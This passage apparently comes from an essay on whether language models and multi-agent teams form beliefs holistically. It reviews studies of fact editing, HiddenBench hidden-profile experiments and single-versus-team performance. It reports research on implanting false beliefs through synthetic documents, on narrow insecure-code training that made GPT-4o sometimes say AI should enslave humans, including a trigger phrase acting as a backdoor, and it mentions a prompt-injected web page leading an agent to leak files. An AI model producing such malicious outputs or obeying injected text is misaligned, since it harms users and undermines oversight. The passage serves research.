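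Attempts to edit single facts had a similar result. Also in 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested methods that alter a model's weights to change a fact, for example so that it names a different British prime minister. The edited models usually gave the new name when asked for it, but failed badly on questions that depended on it, such as who the prime minister was married to. Someone with integrated beliefs who learned of the new prime minister would revise both answers.

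Later work suggests that much depends on how the fact gets into the weights. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues compared direct editing with training a model on many computer-generated documents, such as articles and reports, that take the false fact for granted. They tested whether each implanted fact affected related answers, including estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it survived when the researchers challenged it or asked the model to examine it. They also tested whether the network represented the fact in the way it represents facts it learned normally. Direct editing did poorly on these tests, while training on documents often succeeded.

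It succeeded less well with claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world. These remained fragile, and the network represented them differently from genuine knowledge. This looks a little like Fodor's conservatism, since the claims hardest to implant are those that would disturb the most of what the model has already learned. But much of the model's earlier training text also contradicts these claims, and they may fail for that reason alone, without any process that weighs them against the model's other beliefs.

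Another question is whether a model can combine two facts that it learned separately. The training text must have repeated the facts in Gurnee and colleagues' spider example thousands of times. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans used invented facts, so the models could not have already seen them combined. For example, a model might learn from one set of documents who an invented woman's husband is, and from another where he was born. When asked for her husband's birthplace without a chance to write out any steps, the models failed. They could succeed when one fact was new and the other already familiar. Writing out the steps makes the problem much easier, because the model can put the husband's name in its context first and then look up the birthplace.

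In some cases, though, models have combined evidence spread over many training examples. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model only on distances between known cities and an unnamed city with a code number. The model could then state that the unnamed city was Paris and answer further questions about it, although no single example contained this conclusion. The researchers found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models. Where it works, training itself amounts to something like Fodor's abduction, which is inference to the hypothesis that best fits the evidence.

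These failures do not show that a model has sealed compartments. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that a model that fails a task may have the relevant capacity but be unable to use it in that setting. For example, models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters. Similarly, a network might contain the links it needs to connect two facts but have too few layers left after retrieving the first to retrieve the second. As in the island experiment, the information would be encapsulated only if it stayed unusable after a reminder, and a reminder in the context usually makes it usable.

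### Narrow training with broad effects

Changing what a model does in one area can change its output in areas with no obvious connection. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the security holes. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, for example that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, although the training examples did not mention slavery or any views about people. It gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions.

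In a control experiment, the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad change did not occur. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, not on the code itself. An assistant that secretly harms its users is probably malicious in other ways, while helping a teacher does not suggest malice. A person who drew that inference about a colleague would be reasoning across subjects, like the man who noticed his friend's coffee.

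Training can also confine the change to requests that contain a particular phrase. Betley and colleagues taught another version of the model to write insecure code only when the phrase appeared, and it gave malicious answers only then. Like Lewis on the train and on Nassau Street, it had two sets of dispositions and used one or the other depending on the circumstances. But nobody has shown that it could notice the conflict and resolve it, as Lewis did.

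Gurnee and colleagues produced a broad effect of the opposite kind by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained it to behave differently in those cases. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared on the lens while it worked. Removing these representations eliminated most of the improvement, so what the model was ready to say about its conduct was helping to produce that conduct.

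Such broad effects satisfy part of the access reading of holism, since a change in one area reaches many others. But the change need not follow the evidence. A blow to the head may alter someone's views on several subjects at once without giving her a reason to revise any of them. In the security-class control, a different reason for the same code led to a different result, which is the best evidence that something more orderly happened in Betley and colleagues' case. Even there, the weighing of evidence took place during training, over thousands of small adjustments to the weights. Fodor was concerned with how a thinker settles on a belief in a few seconds, and a model's weights do not change while it is in use.

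That fact makes it hard to count believers. Suppose two people use the same model on the same afternoon, and one of them mentions that the airport has closed. This information can affect everything the model outputs in her conversation, but nothing in the other. Both conversations use the same weights, so they give the same answer about how many legs a spider has, and a change to the weights would affect both. On the access reading, there is one believer for everything the model learned in training and two for everything it has learned since.

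## Experiments on systems of several AI agents

Engineers now build teams of AI agents, each of which is a separate conversation with a language model. The agents may be copies of one model or different models, and each has its own context, its own instructions and often some tools. They communicate by exchanging text, so a researcher can read every message and decide which agent starts with which fact. The researcher can then measure whether a fact given to one agent affects the judgement of the whole system.

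### What each part can use

The simplest arrangement is a single model that calls tools, which are programs such as a weather service, a calendar or a search engine. Every result goes into the model's context, so this arrangement is close to Fodor's picture of the mind. If four tools return the four facts about Ana (the snow, the airport's closure rule, her flight and the medicine that runs out on Thursday night), the model has all of them when it decides whether she needs a refill. It can still go wrong if it doesn't call a tool it needs. If it checks only the calendar and the medicine, the tablets appear to last until the day she gets home, and it has no obvious reason to look up the weather.

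Many systems instead have a lead agent that divides a job among sub-agents. Each sub-agent works in its own context and sends back a summary, so the lead agent has only the summaries to work from. If the medicine sub-agent reports that the tablets run out on Thursday night, the lead agent can work out what that means for Ana's trip. But if the lead agent asks only whether the tablets will last until Ana flies home on Thursday, the sub-agent can accurately answer yes without mentioning that they run out that night, a fact the lead agent needs.

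Agents can also read and write a shared record, much like the workspace that Shanahan and Baars proposed. Ana's agents could reach the right answer as her components did in that workspace, through a chain of messages that starts with one about the snow. Each agent can use its own information and everything on the record, but not what other agents have left out. If the weather agent sees a question about medicine and writes only that it has no reason to recommend a refill, the chain never starts. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares such teams to networks of computers, in which each machine works on local information without automatic access to the state of the whole network.

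Agents can sometimes share their conclusions without the evidence and lose nothing. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites a result that experts can combine their probabilities by multiplication, without disclosing what they know, if their evidence is independent given the right answer. For instance, if a patient is as likely as not to have flu, and two unrelated tests favour flu by three to one and two to one, the combined odds are six to one. A single doctor who had seen both tests would reach the same figure.

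Each of Ana's facts, by contrast, matters only in combination with the others. If each of the four has an even chance of being true, an agent that learns one of them should raise the chance that she needs a refill from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8. Multiplying the effects of the four facts gives about 58 per cent, although together they make the refill certain. A federation can therefore match an integrated reasoner on some questions, so an experimenter needs problems like Ana's to tell them apart.

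### Hidden profiles for language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces a collection of problems called HiddenBench. The problems follow Stasser and Titus's hidden-profile design, in which the shared facts favour a wrong option.

In one problem, four agents choose whether people should go to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four are told that West City has hotels with supplies and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent is also told one fact that the others are not. The first is told that the river is just below the bridge to West City, the second that a dam upstream will release water in a minute, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The first two of these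 facts together rule out West City, and the last two rule out East Town, but no agent has both facts in either pair. The agents are not warned that their information differs.

HiddenBench has 65 problems. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more, of which they kept 57. They kept a problem only if agents given all the facts chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time and agents given only their own share did so at most 20 per cent.

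Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. Most of the problems have three options, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Discussion did help. Before it, the agents were right in only 8 to 22 per cent of cases, because the shared facts had led them to the wrong option. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent as a group and 98 per cent alone with all the facts. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably make better groups.

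On three of the problems, Li and colleagues also tested people.

| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| Groups of GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half the gap for people and about a third of it for the model. The agents were better than people at weighing the facts but worse at bringing them out in discussion. The researchers selected problems that mislead anyone with partial information, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often teams go wrong in ordinary work.

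### What brought the facts out

Li and colleagues then changed the discussion on 18 of the problems to find out where the agents were failing.

| Change to the discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises what the others have disclosed, every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, and the group votes afterwards | 80.0% | 72.7% |
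| Every agent's first message contains all its information | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the facts had been mentioned, the agents used them almost as well as a single agent would. This resembles the second row of the island experiment, in which people blame Tom until somebody reminds them of the fuel tanker. Any agent could have mentioned the facts and the others could have used them, so no part of the system was closed to them. In the terms of the holism test, the groups had access to the facts but did not use them until an agent mentioned them.

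Asking agents to share information was much less effective than imposing a rule. On the three problems from the comparison with people, GPT-4.1 groups reached 37 per cent when the instructions warned them that their information differed, and 47 per cent when told to share all of it. Larger groups also seemed to do worse, with results falling from 51 per cent for three agents to 2 per cent for seven. But the researchers had only five to seven problems for most group sizes, and different ones for each size, so the trend is uncertain.

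A controller can draw out facts from a group of agents without holding any of those facts itself. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller to a group of agents that share a single transcript. After each message, the controller chooses whether to ask for new evidence, an explanation of a disagreement or a challenge to the leading answer, and a fixed rule picks the agent to ask. The version that did best on average applied simple rules to six numbers, such as how much the agents disagreed and how repetitive the last message was. Groups using it solved 83 per cent of HiddenBench problems, compared with 26 per cent when agents spoke in a fixed order.

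Fodor joked that the computers in his head needed somebody in charge. In this system, the component in charge does not integrate information, and the agents do that among themselves. The groups even did better than agents that each received all the facts but did not discuss them, which averaged about 70 per cent. Babu and colleagues suggest that taking in evidence in stages helps a model combine it. Extra computation may explain part of the advantage, because the system tries every available move and compares the results before committing to one.

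HiddenBench's original results come from older models, but the weakness persists. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, ran the problems on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent model. After two rounds of free discussion, groups of its copies voted correctly 25 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a single copy with all the facts. Only 1.7 per cent of the private facts appeared in full in any message, although the count would have missed paraphrased facts. A fresh copy that read the whole transcript made worse decisions than one that read nothing.

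### Weighing facts that everyone can see

Pooling the facts is only part of forming a belief. To study the rest, Imel and colleagues scripted the agents to state every fact they held, then gave all or some of these statements to a separate copy of the model, which made the decision. They wrote 60 problems, each with five facts that support the right option, three true facts that support a rival, and four irrelevant facts. In one, a hospital chooses a scanner supplier on price, electrical safety and speed of repair. The rival has passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. The researchers kept the wording constant and varied which facts all the agents held and which only one agent held.

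A short record needs a rule for which facts to keep. Keeping the facts that the fewest agents had mentioned gave 90 to 97 per cent correct decisions in the classic hidden profile, where the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones were shared. When the helpful facts were shared and the misleading ones were private, the same rule gave 18 to 40 per cent. Keeping the facts relevant to the hospital's criteria did better on average but failed in the hidden profile. Even a perfect relevance filter scored 23 to 31 points lower there than keeping the rarest facts, because misleading facts are relevant too.

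This separates finding the relevant facts from weighing them, which Fodor discussed together. A system can find every fact that bears on a question and still reach the wrong belief if it does not compare how well the facts support each option. Relevance concerns one fact and one question, whereas the balance of evidence depends on the whole set of facts, as the evaluation reading of holism requires.

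The final decision also depended on which agents had held the facts, even when the record contained all of them. Each line of the record began with a list of the agents that had stated it. In the classic arrangement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 73 per cent of the time with these lists and 97 per cent without them. The model gave more weight to facts that more agents had stated. This would be reasonable if the agents had observed the facts independently, but the researchers had given the same sentence to all of them. A reasoner that judged the evidence as a whole would have reached the same verdict however the facts were distributed.

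### One agent against a team

Hidden profiles are artificial, so it matters whether the same loss appears with real documents. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, drew problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For most of them, they identified a minimal set of facts that together settled the answer, where removing any one left it open. Ana's four facts are a set of this kind. They then compared three conditions across eight models:

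- One model received all the decisive facts.
- A team received the same facts, one to each member, and a coordinator questioned the members in turn and made the decision.
- The same team received documents containing the facts, and the members had to find them.

The team's success rate was 22.9 points lower than the single model's, and it fell another 19.9 points when the members had to search. The first drop directly measures how much division lowers the success rate, because the facts and the model stayed the same.

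The coordinator's questions caused part of the loss. In finance problems where one member held most of the facts, nearly every member whose facts the team needed got a turn to speak, but a coordinator without those facts tended to ask for only some of them. In this situation, the coordinator's team trailed teams that took turns by 15.5 points more than it did when each member had one fact. Replacing the coordinator's question with "It is your turn to contribute" removed any clear sign of this extra loss. Ana's lead agent made the same mistake when it asked whether her tablets would last until Thursday. It would have needed some idea of what the right fact was before it could ask for it, which is the frame problem again.

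Messages can also do harm. In a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues gave long documents to team members who had none of the decisive facts. These members wrote messages anyway, and the team's success rate was 21 per cent. The rate rose to 69 per cent when the researchers deleted those messages and left the rest of the record unchanged. Deleting them gave the final decision maker no new decisive facts.

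Training improved the teams' conversations more reliably than their decisions. Park and colleagues rewarded small models only for the quality of the final answer, and the coordinator learned to question every member. Its score on contracts rose from 12 to 22 per cent. On merger agreements, which it had not trained on, it still questioned everyone, but its score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent.

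Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use information theory to explain why a single well-informed agent is hard to outperform. Let *C* be everything in the agent's context, *Y* the right answer, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than *C* does, so I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*). An ideal reader of *C* will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*.

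Real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams of agents to catch up with a single agent when that happens. They tested both on questions that need a chain of several facts, with the same allowance of text for intermediate reasoning. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every allowance except the smallest.

Their inequality would apply to a person too. It compares a reader who has all the information with one who has only reports, and it does not show that either is a single mind. It explains why the lead agent's summaries are, in principle, a weak point however capable the agents are.

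Teams can also fail to use expertise they have already located. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams did worse than their best member, even when the members were told who the expert was and instructed to defer. The same happened when several members each had part of the relevant knowledge. The teams did at least match the average member. These results come from small, older models, including GPT-4o mini, so they show that division can cause this problem but not that it always does.

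### Reasons to keep agents apart

All these comparisons treat a team as a faulty version of one well-informed reasoner. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) reject that standard and argue that major discoveries should come from diverse groups of AI agents, not from one superintelligent model.

The main example is stomach ulcers, which doctors disagreed for decades about whether to attribute to excess acid or bacteria. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on that hypothesis nearly stopped. A few dissenters kept it going, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible. A more uniform community might have abandoned the bacterial hypothesis because the evidence at the time favoured acid.

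Singer and Garzino Demo conclude from cases like this that a diverse group considers more hypotheses, takes longer to settle on a misleading one, and can include both cautious and speculative members. They also cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that a varied group can outperform a group of the best individuals on hard problems, because its members get stuck in different places and one can continue where another has stopped.

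A defender of the single mind can reply that believing a hypothesis is different from investigating it. A single scientist could give bacteria a 5 per cent chance of being the cause and still spend a day a week looking for them. Nothing in holistic belief formation prevents that. Singer and Garzino Demo's better point is that a single reasoner has a single set of blind spots. If a model's training left a gap in its knowledge of some chemical reaction, asking it to criticise its own answer will probably not expose the gap, since the critic has the same training. They make the same criticism of mixture-of-experts models, whose experts learn together to reduce one shared error.

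The agents in HiddenBench were separated in the wrong way for this purpose, because they kept different evidence to themselves and quickly agreed on an answer. The doctors who worked on ulcers had largely public evidence but disagreed about what it showed. A group that pools its facts but keeps considering several hypotheses would do well on hidden profiles and also have the benefits that Singer and Garzino Demo describe.

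Instructing agents to disagree has had mixed results. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to dissent, GPT-4.1 groups improved from 23 to 49 per cent on three problems, but Gemini 2.5 Flash groups fell from 89 to 31 per cent. Mixing models has looked more promising. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared mixed teams of stronger and weaker models with teams of only strong ones, on questions that required searching for information. When the agents debated and then voted, mixed teams of OpenAI models scored 0.53 against 0.50, Anthropic's scored 0.47 against 0.37, and Google's scored 0.42 against 0.43. But the models in each team came from one company and differed mainly in capability, so this is only a weak test of whether combining models with different blind spots helps.

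Separation also limits the spread of errors, as in Egan's argument that a fragmented mind can quarantine a false belief. Park and colleagues estimated both sides of that trade-off by editing transcripts of discussions among agents. Removing the sentences in which one agent had relied on another's mistake raised success by 1 to 8 points, while adding sentences that correctly combined different agents' facts raised it by 6 to 18 points. In these problems, the gain from combining information was larger than the damage from shared mistakes. The balance would shift if more of the agents' claims were false.

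In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for systems of deliberately limited agents that keep some information apart. For example, a company's assistant should not give one agent the combined ability to read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company, because a malicious page could then get the files out. They warn that a lead agent with unrestricted access would recreate the single powerful system the design is meant to avoid. They would regard a system that passed the access reading of the holism test as a security failure. They accept, however, that a single agent may do better when a task depends on keeping everything in one context.

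### Copies that share weights but not contexts

Each group in the main HiddenBench comparison consisted of copies of one model. Sharing weights did not give the copies access to each other's facts, because the facts were only in their separate contexts.

The number of believers in such a group depends on how the test is read. On the access reading, it depends on whether messages count as access to another copy's context. If they do, four copies with a shared record are one believer, but so are four unrelated models with a shared record, and so are two friends who talk by telephone. If they don't, the copies share only what they learned in training, as two conversations with one model do. No whole number describes this case well, as Nagel concluded about split-brain patients.

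The use reading depends on what actually happens, so its verdict on the same copies can differ between conditions. Four copies of GPT-4.1 that solve 3.7 per cent of the problems are clearly not using one another's information. When every first message contains all of an agent's facts, they solve 92.6 per cent and come close to counting as one believer. The weights and the facts are the same in both cases, and only the rule about the first message differs. The verdict on split-brain patients also changed between the laboratory and ordinary life, but here a programmer could switch between one believer and four as often as she liked.

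Agreement among copies of a model is poor evidence that they are one believer. The copies will usually name the same capital for France and make the same mistakes about the country without communicating, because the same training process produced them all. Two people who learned geography from the same faulty atlas would also share its mistakes. A better test, used in Ana's case, is to change a fact in one copy's context and see whether the other copies' answers change.

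One condition from the split-brain cases is that a believer can bring any two of its beliefs together by reflection. This condition seems to favour counting four believers, since no copy can combine its fact with another's until a message arrives. But the difference between reflecting and receiving a message is less clear for these systems than for people. A person who hears a friend's memory does not thereby remember the event. If an engineer pastes one copy's whole context into another's, however, the second copy can use that text in the same way as text it received directly, and the first copy can then stop running. Two friends cannot combine their beliefs like this. People devised the holism test with brains in mind, and it has no agreed way to count believers before and after such a transfer.
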